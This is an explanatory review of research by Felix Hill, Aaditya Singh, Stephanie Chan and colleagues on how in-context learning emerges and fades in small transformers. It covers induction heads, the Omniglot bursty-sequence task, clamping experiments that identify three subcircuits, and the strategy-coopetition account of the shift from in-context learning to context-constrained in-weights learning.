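# Felix Hill and collaborators on how in-context learning forms and fades: the induction-head and strategy-coopetition papers

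## In-context learning and the puzzle it posed by 2023

In-context learning (ICL) is a neural network's ability to use examples in its input to answer a new query, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model can read five customer comments, each tagged with an arbitrary code letter, work out the code, and tag a sixth correctly. ICL drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, a large language model whose developers had not explicitly trained it to learn this way. GPT-3 is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models.

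Between 2022 and 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London wrote four connected papers on how training gives a transformer the ability to learn in context (ICL) and, more surprisingly, how further training can remove it. In the last two, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues look for the mechanism inside small transformers. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) covers how the circuit that performs ICL forms, and *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) covers how ICL later fades.

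Felix Hill co-wrote all four papers. Hill studied pure mathematics at Oxford, completed a Cambridge doctorate on how neural networks learn from text, and became a research scientist at DeepMind in 2016, according to the speaker's profile in Hill's lecture *Deep Learning for Language Understanding* (2020). Aaditya Singh, the first author of the last three papers, interned on the DeepMind language team that Hill led with Jane X. Wang. Singh's CV lists Hill and Andrew Saxe of the Gatsby Unit as joint doctoral supervisors. Stephanie Chan of Google DeepMind led the first paper and worked on the rest. The co-authors dedicated the 2025 paper to Hill's memory, writing that Hill's mentorship made the whole research programme possible.

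### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model, but pictures and labels in the experiments described here. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result back. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total at each position the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because a later layer receives information from an earlier one only through what the earlier one has added to the stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible output.

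Attention heads move information from one position to another, and each layer has several working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query *q* = *W*<sub>Q</sub>*x*, a key *k* = *W*<sub>K</sub>*x* and a value *v* = *W*<sub>V</sub>*x* from the residual stream *x*, where the *W*s are matrices of trained weights. The head takes the dot product of the query at position *i* with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*. A softmax turns these products into positive attention weights *A*<sub>ij</sub> that sum to one. The head then adds *W*<sub>O</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *A*<sub>ij</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub> to the residual stream at position *i*. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head draws information from, and the values determine what information it moves. Most transformers also have feedforward layers, known as MLPs, which work on each position separately.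 The main experiments in the 2024 and 2025 papers use transformers without MLPs.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The loss is zero when that probability is 1, and log 2, or about 0.69, when the network splits the probability evenly between the correct label and one other. Over many steps, the weights come to store associations, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Answering from these associations, whatever the input contains, is called in-weights learning (IWL).

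### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues found that transformers with two attention layers can perform a simple form of ICL with a pair of heads. An example is the sequence A 0 B 1 A, where A and B are exemplars (single images of handwritten characters), 0 and 1 are their labels, and the last A is the query. The correct output is 0 because the earlier A was labeled 0.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. The residual stream at position 2 then holds "0" and "preceded by A", and the stream at position 4 holds "1" and "preceded by B". In the second layer, an induction head forms its query from the final A and compares it with keys built from the copied information. The match is at position 2, so most of the attention goes there. The value at position 2 carries the label, which the head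 copies to the final position, raising the probability of 0.

If the two labels in the input are swapped, the same weights produce a 1. This match-and-copy procedure works whatever A and 0 are, but it needs two layers. In an ordinary one-layer transformer, the key at position 2 could reflect only the label 0, not the A before it.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training to study how much of the ICL in real language models comes from this circuit. They measured ICL more broadly than the tagging example suggests, as a model's loss on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th. This difference stayed below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) early in training. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, it jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, for models of many sizes. At 0.4 nats,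 a model gives the correct late token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct early one, on a geometric average. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump, a sudden drop called a phase change. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little ICL.

The change was visible in how the models predicted single words. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursley" after its first appearances, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

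Because timing alone is weak evidence of cause, Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. They altered the attention heads so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models then acquired ICL, and deeper ones acquired it sooner. In small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the ICL. They did not run these ablations on their largest models, and they acknowledged that some other development, such as a general ability to compose layers, might produce induction heads and ICL together.

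Later experiments have filled part of that gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on synthetic token sequences, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance without their induction heads. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, and removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The evidence is less clear for few-shot performance, where a prompt demonstrates a task several times. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, cite a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt in which few-shot performance depended mainly on "function-vector" heads, which transmit a representation of the task. Many of those heads, though, had started out behaving as induction heads. Induction heads seem to be an important part of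 ICL in language models, but not all of it.

### A task with two routes to the answer

ICL and IWL are hard to tell apart in ordinary text, because a model that finishes a sentence correctly may have used either. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) therefore built an artificial task in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, and the three later papers all use versions of it. The task uses images from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from the world's alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each character is a class with a number as its label. The transformer sees eight image–label pairs and then a query image, and has to output the query's label.

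Each character keeps the same label during training, as in ordinary supervised learning. In a bursty sequence, the query's class also appears among the examples in the input. Chan and colleagues included three examples of that class and three of another, so that the network could not succeed by repeating the most common label. The network can label the query correctly either by matching it to an example or by having memorised the character. Training rewards both strategies equally, so only special test sequences can show which one the network relies on.

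| Sequence | Shortened example | Correct output | Strategy that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (bursty) | X 23, Y 24, X 23, … X | 23 | ICL or IWL |
| ICL test | X 0, Y 1, X 0, … X | 0 | ICL only; chance is 1 in 2 |
| IWL test | A 0, C 2, F 5, … X | 23 | IWL only; chance is usually 1 in 1,600 |

The ICL test reassigns the labels 0 and 1 in every sequence, and Chan and colleagues normally ran it on characters that were not in the training data. The IWL test uses the same labels as training, but no example in the sequence matches the query.

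### Data that favour in-context learning

Chan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer, varying one property of the training data at a time. A larger share of bursty sequences raised ICL and lowered IWL. Increasing the number of classes had the same effect. With 90 per cent of sequences bursty, ICL improved as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and improved again at 12,800, which they created by rotating and flipping the images. Fewer encounters with each character cannot fully explain the lower IWL, because the 1,600-class network was slower to memorise even after an equal number of encounters per class.

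The most surprising result came from varying the images within each class. ICL was weak when each class consisted of one unchanging image, stronger with noisy copies of that image, and tended to be stronger still with all 20 people's drawings. More variation makes recognition harder, which should hurt any strategy, but it hurt memorising more than matching. Giving each class several possible labels also helped ICL.

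In most of these runs, the network either memorised classes or showed ICL, but not both. The results depended on how skewed the data were, with the class of rank *x* appearing with probability proportional to 1/*x*<sup>α</sup>. With α = 0, all classes were equally common and the network showed only ICL. High values of α destroyed ICL. But around α = 1, close to the skew of words in natural languages, the network memorised the ten most common classes and still used context for new ones. Recurrent networks of matching size, an older design without attention heads, never rose above chance on the ICL test.

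### The ability fades

Chan and colleagues had noticed that some networks lost their early bias towards ICL as training continued. This is easy to explain when some of the data was not bursty. A network cannot use matching to answer a query that has no match in its context, so it eventually has to learn IWL.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ruled out that explanation in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They made every training sequence bursty, used 1,600 classes with 20 exemplars each, and trained for up to 50 million steps, whereas the earlier work had stopped at 500,000. ICL rose, peaked after the point where the earlier runs had stopped, and then declined. The training loss kept falling, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline. The network saw fewer than two billion of the more than 10<sup>27</sup> possible sequences, so it had not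 run out of new ones.

This transience appeared in nearly every setting they tested. Depth had no consistent effect. More classes raised the peak and slowed the decline, while increasing the exemplars per class from 10 to 20 raised the peak but steepened the decline. Moderate skew delayed both the rise and the decline. Replacing the images with word vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models, produced the same rise and fall on all eight datasets they built. The main evidence rests on two training runs per setting, but later work supports it. In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues reported an early rise and gradual decline on the same Omniglot task, averaged over four runs.

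The remedy that worked was L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights by adding the sum of the squared weights, times a constant, to the loss. With enough of it, ICL stopped declining for as long as the experiments ran, though the network then learned little or nothing in its weights. When the constant exceeded 0.0001, the penalty was too strong and the decline returned. Singh and colleagues inferred that ICL needs smaller weights overall than IWL does. Penalising only the MLP layers or only the image encoder also protected ICL, but penalising only the attention layers did not. Since earlier research had located memorised facts in MLP layers, this suggested that the memorising and matching parts of the network compete, and that restraining the memorising parts preserves the matching ones.

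Wider networks, which have more room in the residual stream, lost ICL more slowly, which is also consistent with competition between the strategies. Width might have just made ICL better, so they also trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve. Extra width consistently helped IWL but did not consistently help ICL. This evidence for competition is reasonable but indirect, because nobody had yet looked at the circuits. They conjectured that memorising wins because softmax attention always puts a little weight on the wrong tokens, so a copied label is never quite certain and a more exact method would still reduce the loss.

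If the network had switched to IWL, it should have done well on the IWL test, but its accuracy there rose very slowly, even while its accuracy on training sequences was 100 per cent. Singh and colleagues attributed this to the test sequences being unlike any in training. In an appendix, they tried a variant in which the correct label appeared in the input next to the wrong image, and the networks did better. This was an early sign of the hybrid strategy that the 2025 paper named context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL).

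None of these experiments involved a full language model. Singh and colleagues suggested that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of natural language might delay the loss of ICL in such models, and warned developers who train small models for very long periods to test for ICL directly.

Two questions remained open at the end of 2023. The first was how training, which follows changes that lower the loss, produces both a previous-token head and an induction head, and does so abruptly. An induction head has nothing to match against until a previous-token head has done its copying, and a previous-token head presumably does nothing to lower the loss until an induction head reads its output. The 2024 paper answers this question by splitting the circuit into three interacting subcircuits. The second question was why training builds the induction circuit and then abandons it, if long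 training ends in a different strategy that was available from the start.

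## 2024: how an induction circuit forms

In the earlier experiments, a network could answer by matching or by memorising, which made it hard to watch the matching circuit develop. For the 2024 paper, Singh and colleagues therefore prevented the network from solving the task by memorising. They reassigned the labels at random in every training sequence, so a character's label in one sequence gives no information about its label in the next, and only ICL can solve the task.

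Each sequence has the form A 0 B 1 A. The data has 50 classes, with one exemplar each, and five labels. The classes make 1,225 pairs, and the researchers trained on eight of the ten possible pairs of labels. Each combination of a class pair and a label pair has eight arrangements, depending on which exemplar comes first, which label comes first and which exemplar is the query. That gives 78,400 training sequences. The transformer has two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs, and a full training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

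The loss first plateaued at log 2, where the network gave about equal probability to the two labels in the sequence. It was therefore right half the time, compared with one time in five if it had guessed among all five labels. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent. The network also did well on 100 classes it had never seen and on the two held-out pairs of labels, so it had learned a general procedure. During the drop, heads in the second layer began to attend more to the correct label than to the incorrect one, as induction heads do.

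### Eight heads for one job

All eight second-layer heads behaved to some degree like induction heads. Removing Head 3, the strongest, from the finished network lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head made almost no difference.

Singh and colleagues then did the reverse, switching off all the second-layer heads except one. Head 3 alone reached 98 per cent accuracy, and Head 2 alone reached 75 per cent. The seven weaker heads together did about as well as Head 3 by itself. The heads' contributions add up, so the network can lose one without much harm, and a head can wrongly appear to do nothing when it is the only one switched off.

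When the researchers trained the network with only one second-layer head active from the start, it learned the task whichever head they chose, but later than the full network did. The additional heads therefore speed up learning but are not necessary for it. Head 3 learned fastest alone and also emerged first in the full network, but the other heads did not emerge in the same order as they learned alone. Later heads may form to correct the errors of earlier ones, but the evidence for this was mixed. Head 5 did worse than usual on the sequences that Head 3 got wrong, yet it made almost no errors in copying two labels that Head 3 was more likely to miscopy.

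The first layer also had redundant heads. Three were previous-token heads, and their connections to the induction heads were many-to-many. One previous-token head could support three induction heads, and Head 3 could work with any of the three previous-token heads. The other five first-layer heads helped with copying. Removing them while holding the second layer's attention fixed cut accuracy to 34 per cent. The induction head in this network depended on what these five heads had added as well as on the label's token, whereas in the textbook circuit it takes the label directly from that token.

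### A toy model of the plateau

To explain the sudden drop, Singh and colleagues extended a toy model by Jermyn and Shlegeris in which several components are useful only in combination. Three vectors **a**, **b** and **c** have to reproduce a target product, and the loss is

*L* = ½ Σ<sub>ijk</sub> (*a*<sub>i</sub><sup>true</sup>*b*<sub>j</sub><sup>true</sup>*c*<sub>k</sub><sup>true</sup> − *a*<sub>i</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub>*c*<sub>k</sub>)².

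The simplest case has one number in each vector and a target of 1, so that *L* = ½(1 − *abc*)². The slope of the loss with respect to *a* is −(1 − *abc*)*bc*, and the slopes for *b* and *c* have the same form, so all three are zero at the origin. A small step ε in all three numbers lowers the loss by about ε³, while the same step with one sign reversed raises it by about ε³. The origin is therefore a saddle, a flat point with both downhill and uphill directions. It is hard to leave because the loss changes so little nearby. With ε = 0.1, the loss falls only from 0.5 to 0.499.

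If *c* already has its final value of 1, the same step in *a* and *b* lowers the loss to 0.490. If *b* and *c* both have their final values, a step of 0.1 in *a* alone lowers it to 0.405. The slope is then −(1 − *a*), which is proportional to the remaining error, so the error shrinks exponentially with no plateau. This suggests that one could find the components of a real circuit by supplying everything else in finished form and checking whether the remaining part learns smoothly.

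### Clamping the circuit

Singh and colleagues call this method clamping. They hold chosen activations at set values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. The idea comes from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control particular neurons.

The more common approach is to save checkpoints from an ordinary training run and measure each component in them. This can mislead, since a component may develop late only because the others did. In the toy model, **a** appears to jump even with the final **b** and **c** substituted at every checkpoint, because **a** had almost no gradient while the real **b** and **c** were small. Similarly, the transformer's ability to copy labels seemed to arrive suddenly when measured at checkpoints, but it developed smoothly when the matching was clamped from the start of training.

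To decide what to clamp, the researchers divided the induction circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. That head copies the previous token's information into the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. The second-layer head matches the query to the same key.
5. The second-layer head copies the value to the output.

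They then clamped different combinations, using Head 3 as the induction head.

| Clamped | Still learning | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Steps 1–5 | Plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Step 1 | Steps 2–5 | Phase change of similar shape |
| Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 3–5 | Sharper phase change, about 75,000 iterations |
| Steps 1, 2, 4 and the query and key part of 3 | Copying the label | Smooth and exponential |
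| Step 5 and the value part of 3 | Finding the label | Short plateau, then a phase change of about 50,000 iterations |
| Steps 1, 2, 5 and the value part of 3 | Matching query to key | Closer to exponential |

Supplying a perfect previous-token attention pattern made little difference, although researchers had often tracked that pattern as a sign that induction heads were on the way. Supplying the whole first-layer computation shortened the phase change a good deal. From these curves Singh and colleagues identified three subcircuits:

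- **Subcircuit A** attends to the previous token and copies it forward (steps 1 and 2).
- **Subcircuit B** matches the query to the right key (step 4 and the query and key part of step 3).
- **Subcircuit C** copies the label to the output (step 5 and the value part of step 3).

Earlier researchers had often proposed the first two. Subcircuit C was the new one, because most had assumed that copying was easy to learn.

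The evidence is stronger for B and C than for A. The researchers trained B and C each on its own, but none of their clamps left A as the only part to learn. The evidence that A is one smooth component is therefore how the curve changed when they supplied A. Their clamp on steps 1 and 2 also kept the copied information separate from the token's own, which made the remaining task a little easier than in a normal network.

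### Classes, labels and vocabulary

The subcircuits also help to explain why adding classes or labels delayed the phase change, which the full network's loss curve could not show. Clamping the other subcircuits separated the two effects. More classes slowed B, presumably because the network had to tell more characters apart, but did not affect C. More labels slowed C considerably, while B developed as quickly as before.

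Singh and colleagues conjectured from the second result that a larger vocabulary may delay the formation of induction heads in language models, if it makes copying harder as more labels did here. They did not test this on language models. Developers often prefer a large vocabulary because it fits more text into the same number of tokens.

Later results support the same conclusion. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained small transformers to recall which token had followed another in a list of pairs. The plateau's length grew as the vocabulary size to the power 0.79, so doubling the vocabulary made it about 1.7 times as long. But a larger vocabulary in this task adds tokens to match as well as tokens to copy, so the delay may not come from C. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that ordinary transformers fail a trivial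 copying task when the vocabulary is large. They attribute this to the output layer, which is far narrower than the vocabulary and loses much of the training signal passing back into the network. When they added a component that predicts the next token by pointing at an earlier position, models of 1.7 billion parameters reached the ordinary models' final loss 1.25 to 2 times faster. This supports the idea that copying is a bottleneck, but is only indirect evidence about when induction heads form.

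### Which part comes first

Clamping shows which components interact, but it does not give the order in which they develop in a normal run. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved an order for a simplified transformer with two attention layers of one head each. They first showed that when all weights start at zero, training on an idealised version of the task can move them in only 19 directions, however large the model. In experiments, just three of the 19 accounted for the induction head:

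- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the query attend to the label whose preceding item matches.
- γ sends the retrieved label to the output.

If only these three can change, they always emerge in the order γ, β, α. With *N* item–label pairs in the input, γ emerges in time proportional to *N* and the other two in time proportional to *N*², so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the time until ICL emerges.

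The reason for this order also explains how two heads can develop when each seems to need the other first. Each can start to form before the other is finished. Untrained attention spreads evenly over the input, so the last layer receives an average of everything in it. That average includes a little of the correct label, which is enough for γ to start learning. In the first layer, evenly spread attention also gives every position a faint trace of the items before it, and each item's trace is strongest at its own label, which comes right after it. This gives β a weak signal to match on. Once β and γ are in place, sharper first-layer attention helps immediately, and α follows quickly.

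The parameters γ, β and α look much like subcircuits C, B and A, in that order. This is my inference, not a comparison Muşat and colleagues make, and the fit is loose. The plateau at log 2 does seem to match the stage when only γ has emerged, because the network then already outputs labels from the input without choosing between them. But in the 2024 network, first-layer heads contributed directly to the output at that stage, a route the three-parameter model lacks. The proof also assumes that all inputs are at right angles to one another and that the query always refers to the last pair.

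Zucchet and colleagues tested a model closer to an ordinary transformer, with MLPs and a standard optimiser. The plateau grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, not far from the predicted exponent of 2. They saw a single phase change in which both attention layers learned at the same time. This may be compatible with the proof, where α follows β quickly, but the strict order appears only in the simplified model.

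### Induction heads in language models

Both of those studies suggest that longer inputs delay induction heads, but the relation is less simple in language models. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that the number of training updates before the heads form is proportional to 1/(*B*<sup>0.37</sup>*C*<sup>0.62</sup>), where *B* is the number of texts per update and *C* is the length of each text in tokens. Doubling the length cuts the number of updates by about a third, but the model reads about 30 per cent more tokens before the heads form. Longer texts make it harder to find a match, but they also put more tokens into each update and contain more repeated word pairs. Aoyama and colleagues think these benefits outweigh the difficulty in natural text.

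Their formula predicted the timing closely (a correlation of 0.986) for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. This gives some reason to expect findings about timing in small networks to carry over to larger ones. Whether the heads formed at all depended on the data. In artificial text based on real word-pair statistics, they never formed when a repeated word had only a 10 per cent chance of being followed by the same word as before, no matter how often words repeated.

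The 2024 paper treats the circuit as staying in place once it forms, at least during its short training runs. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three language models, each with about a billion active parameters, through up to ten checkpoints. All three could perform induction early in training, but the heads responsible changed. Of all the heads in the first or final induction circuit, only about a third were in both. In one model, the two strongest early induction heads had lost almost all of their induction-like attention by the end of training.

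Xu switched off the faded heads to see whether they still mattered. Some had become attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text, and removing these no longer affected induction. Others now attended to earlier occurrences of the current token, and removing one of these still lowered accuracy by three percentage points. A head can therefore stop looking like an induction head and still be part of the circuit. The circuits had only three to six heads, and Xu had only one training run per model, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. The redundancy that Singh and colleagues found would make this turnover possible, since other heads can compensate for one that fades.

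The dependence on previous-token heads seems to hold at this scale. In a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu removed those heads from two of the same models, and accuracy on an artificial induction test fell to zero, while removing random heads did not reduce it. The drops were small, however, because accuracy had been only 4 per cent and 1 per cent to begin with.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested how much ICL needs the phase change. They trained a one-billion-parameter model without counting its loss on tokens that an induction head could have predicted, which were 32 per cent of the total. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than an ordinary model's. The phase change disappeared, and only one head became strong at matching, against 12 in the ordinary model. Ignoring the loss on the same number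 of random tokens had almost no effect on repetition, so the drop came from removing the training signal for copying.

When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained layer containing previous-token heads into an untrained network, the best matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The random starting weights may therefore already contain a weak tendency to match, which appears once subcircuit A is in place.

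The model with suppressed copying could still learn from examples when the answer was not there to copy, as in completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Over 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5 per cent, close to the ordinary model's 20.6 per cent. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1. These results suggest that the abrupt change explained by the three subcircuits belongs mainly to copying, and that other kinds of ICL can develop without it. They do not prove that such learning can happen without any induction heads, because the model kept some ability to copy.

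## 2025: why in-context learning appears and then gives way

Only ICL could solve the 2024 task, so training never favoured any other strategy. For the 2025 paper, Singh and colleagues restored the conditions under which ICL fades, but again used a two-layer, attention-only network small enough to analyse in detail. Singh led the work and Chan and Saxe supervised it, according to Singh's doctoral thesis, *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (2025). Hill and Moskovitz contributed some code and feedback in the early stages.

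### Four tests for three strategies

Each character again keeps one label throughout training, and every sequence is bursty. The data has 12,800 classes with 20 exemplars each. Each sequence has two exemplar–label pairs and a query. One of the pairs shows the query's class, usually in a different drawing.

Suppose that in training X always has the label 24, Y has 37 and Z has 41. The table shows what each strategy would output when the query is X.

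| Sequence | Input | Counted as correct | ICL answers | CIWL answers | IWL answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24, Y 37, X | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| ICL test | X 0, Y 1, X | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 24 |
| IWL test | Y 37, Z 41, X | 24 | 37 or 41 | 37 or 41 | 24 |
| CIWL test | Y 37, Z 24, X | 24 | 37 or 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Flip test | X 37, Y 24, X | 37 | 37 | 24 | 24 |

In context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), the network outputs whichever label in the input its weights associate with the query, regardless of which exemplar that label is next to. The CIWL test alone cannot distinguish CIWL from IWL, since both give the answer 24, but a network that passes it and fails the IWL test must be using CIWL.

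A network can have both ICL and CIWL at once. The Flip test shows which one determines the output, with a score of 100 per cent meaning ICL and zero meaning CIWL. On these tests the researchers compared only the two labels in the input, so chance is 50 per cent. The IWL test leaves the correct label out of the input, so for that test they compared all 12,800 labels.

### From ICL to CIWL

ICL came first and was near its peak by about 3 million training sequences, when the network answered most Flip sequences from the examples. CIWL was already growing by then, and the two strategies coexisted until about 20 million sequences. Over that period the Flip score fell past 50 per cent to zero, while accuracy on the CIWL test rose to almost 100 per cent. Different random starting weights changed when the switch happened but not its general course, and the order of the training data made almost no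 difference.

Pure IWL hardly developed. Even after a run 16 times as long, accuracy on the IWL test was only 0.08 per cent, ten times the chance level of 0.008 per cent. The researchers did find a weak memorising path that bypasses the attention heads. With every head switched off, the network still favoured the correct label on 62 per cent of the CIWL sequences. Cutting that path and leaving the heads on lowered accuracy only from 98.7 to 96.7 per cent.

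### How CIWL works

At the end of training, the second-layer heads attend from the query X to the label 24, wherever it appears in the input, and copy it to the output. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues called this kind of pattern a skip-trigram, because it links three tokens that need not be adjacent: a label, a later query and the label again as output. These heads can only copy labels that are in the input, so CIWL fails the IWL test.

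To check the copying, Singh and colleagues switched off all but one of the second-layer heads and forced the remaining head to divide its attention between the two labels in set proportions. The output followed the attention almost perfectly, whichever head they used.

The first layer contributes almost nothing directly to the output. Removing its direct contribution lowered accuracy on the CIWL test from 98.7 to 98.5 per cent. The second layer depends heavily on it, though, as the researchers found by removing the first layer's input to one part of the second-layer computation at a time:

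| First-layer input removed from | Accuracy on the CIWL test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| Values | 59.3% |
| Keys | 57.5% |
| Queries | 95.4% |

The second-layer heads take their relevant keys and values from the label positions and their query from the final position. They therefore rely on what the first layer added at the label positions, and very little on what it added at the final position.

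This dependence is odd, because a one-layer transformer trained on the same data learned CIWL just as well. The two-layer network had more structure than its final strategy required, and the extra structure resembled an induction circuit, whose second layer also takes its keys from what the first layer has added.

Only eight small heads, of eight dimensions each, store associations for 12,800 classes. Singh and colleagues suspect that the heads do this in superposition, with overlapping patterns spread across several heads, but their evidence is preliminary. All eight heads give the correct label about 0.8 of their attention on average, but they can differ widely on a single sequence. Sharpening one head's attention raises accuracy when that head works alone, but often lowers it when all eight are active. Unlike in the 2024 network, the heads' contributions do not simply add up.

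The evidence for superposition is better in language models. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), He, Wang and colleagues trained layers of thousands of tiny heads, with only a few active at a time, to reproduce the attention layers of two language models. About a quarter of the tiny heads did work that the original models spread over several heads. One of them, which predicts "you" by induction, corresponded almost equally to two original heads. This makes superposition more plausible in the 2025 network, but He and colleagues did not study that network or its skip-trigrams.

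### One second layer for two strategies

CIWL resembles an induction circuit and uses the same second-layer heads that served as induction heads while ICL was dominant. The change is in the first layer. Early on, its heads attend from each label to the exemplar before it, as previous-token heads do. As ICL fades, they increasingly attend from each label to itself.

The Flip sequence X 37, Y 24, X shows how this could change the answer. While the first-layer heads attend to the previous token, the position of 37 holds information about X. The query matches there, so the network answers 37. After the switch, each label position holds information derived from the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer has learned to turn a label into a typical example of its class, so that 24 becomes roughly a standard X. The query then matches at 24, and the same second layer copies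 24 to the output. They could not verify this directly, partly because the heads seem to work in superposition.

The evidence that the second layer is shared is stronger. The researchers first replaced the second layer and output weights of every checkpoint in one training run with those from the end of the run, when the network used CIWL. For checkpoints from the end of the initial plateau onwards, the combined networks scored about the same as the originals on every test, and they performed ICL when the originals did.

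The researchers then did the reverse, keeping the input embedding and first layer from one checkpoint and taking everything else from later ones. The network still behaved as it had at the earlier checkpoint, no matter how late in training the second layer came from. The move from ICL to CIWL therefore happens almost entirely in the first layer.

Singh writes that the two strategies share two of the three subcircuits described in the 2024 paper. Since the strategies share the second layer, the shared subcircuits must be B, which matches the query to a key, and C, which copies the label. The strategies compete over the first layer, where ICL needs subcircuit A and CIWL needs heads that attend to the label itself.

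### How CIWL helps ICL to appear

If CIWL is the better strategy in the long run and does not need an induction circuit, it is not clear why ICL appears at all. Singh and colleagues trained the same kind of network on data that only ICL could solve, with random labels in every sequence as in 2024, and the loss got stuck at the log 2 plateau. ICL had appeared quickly on the ordinary bursty data, so it was easier to learn when another strategy also worked.

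The 2024 network got past this plateau on ICL-only data, but it had to distinguish only 50 classes, with one exemplar of each. Matching is presumably much harder to learn from scratch with 12,800 classes.

The researchers then repeated the ICL-only training with the second layer and output weights clamped to their final values from the ordinary run. The network now learned ICL quickly, even though the clamped weights came from a network that had ended up using CIWL.

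This network had performed ICL earlier in its training, which might have left a useful trace in the second layer. For a stricter test, the researchers trained a network on CIWL-only data, built like the CIWL test sequences so that matching the query to an example never helped. They took second-layer and output weights from different points in this run and clamped them during new ICL-only training. Singh notes that both runs started from the same random weights, so that the new first layer would not also have to learn a differently oriented internal code.

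ICL emerged only when the weights came from between 9.8 and 31.5 million sequences into the CIWL-only run. Earlier weights had presumably not yet learned to match and copy. Later weights had probably become too specialised for CIWL, since nothing in their training data kept them suitable for ICL.

This is the best evidence for cooperation, because ICL played no part in producing the weights that helped it. How CIWL helps in an ordinary run is less clear, because ICL was near its peak there by about 3 million sequences, well before the CIWL-only run had a usable second layer. The two runs used different data, so their timings may not be comparable. Still, the gap suggests that in ordinary training the two strategies build the second layer together, rather than CIWL building it first.

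CIWL's help is also temporary. When the researchers switched the CIWL-only network to ordinary bursty data early in training, ICL appeared and then faded as usual, but when they switched it after CIWL had fully formed, ICL never appeared. Singh and colleagues call this relationship strategy coopetition, a term from game theory for rivals that also cooperate. Their example is the early twentieth-century Hollywood studios, which competed for talent and audiences but negotiated with labour unions together.

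### Three conditions and two rejected explanations

Singh and colleagues conclude that ICL can appear temporarily under three conditions:

- **Useful:** ICL lowers the loss on the training data. Bursty data guarantees this.
- **On the way:** ICL lies close to the path by which the network learns CIWL, because the two share the second layer.
- **Fast:** ICL forms before CIWL is complete.

The "fast" condition may explain why Chan and colleagues saw no ICL on some kinds of data in 2022. When the two-layer network was trained on 1,600 classes with 20 exemplars each, ICL rose and fell only weakly and never became dominant. With five exemplars per class, it did not appear at all. Singh and colleagues suspect that CIWL forms too quickly when there are fewer associations to learn.

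*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a similar race in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. Its data mixes pairs of tokens that the network can memorise with rare pairs that only ICL can solve. Memorising develops first and leaves less gradient for ICL, so the induction head forms late, and the delay grows as the rare pairs become rarer. But the memorised strategy there is pure IWL, and its direction in the weights is separate from the three that ICL uses. An in-weights strategy that shares nothing with ICL seems only to hinder it, which is consistent with the "on the way" condition.

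Singh and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the temporary appearance of ICL. One was that ICL is a necessary step towards CIWL. They trained a network on bursty data while preventing the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, which made ICL impossible. CIWL developed along almost the same curve as before, so it does not need ICL, even though it helps ICL to appear.

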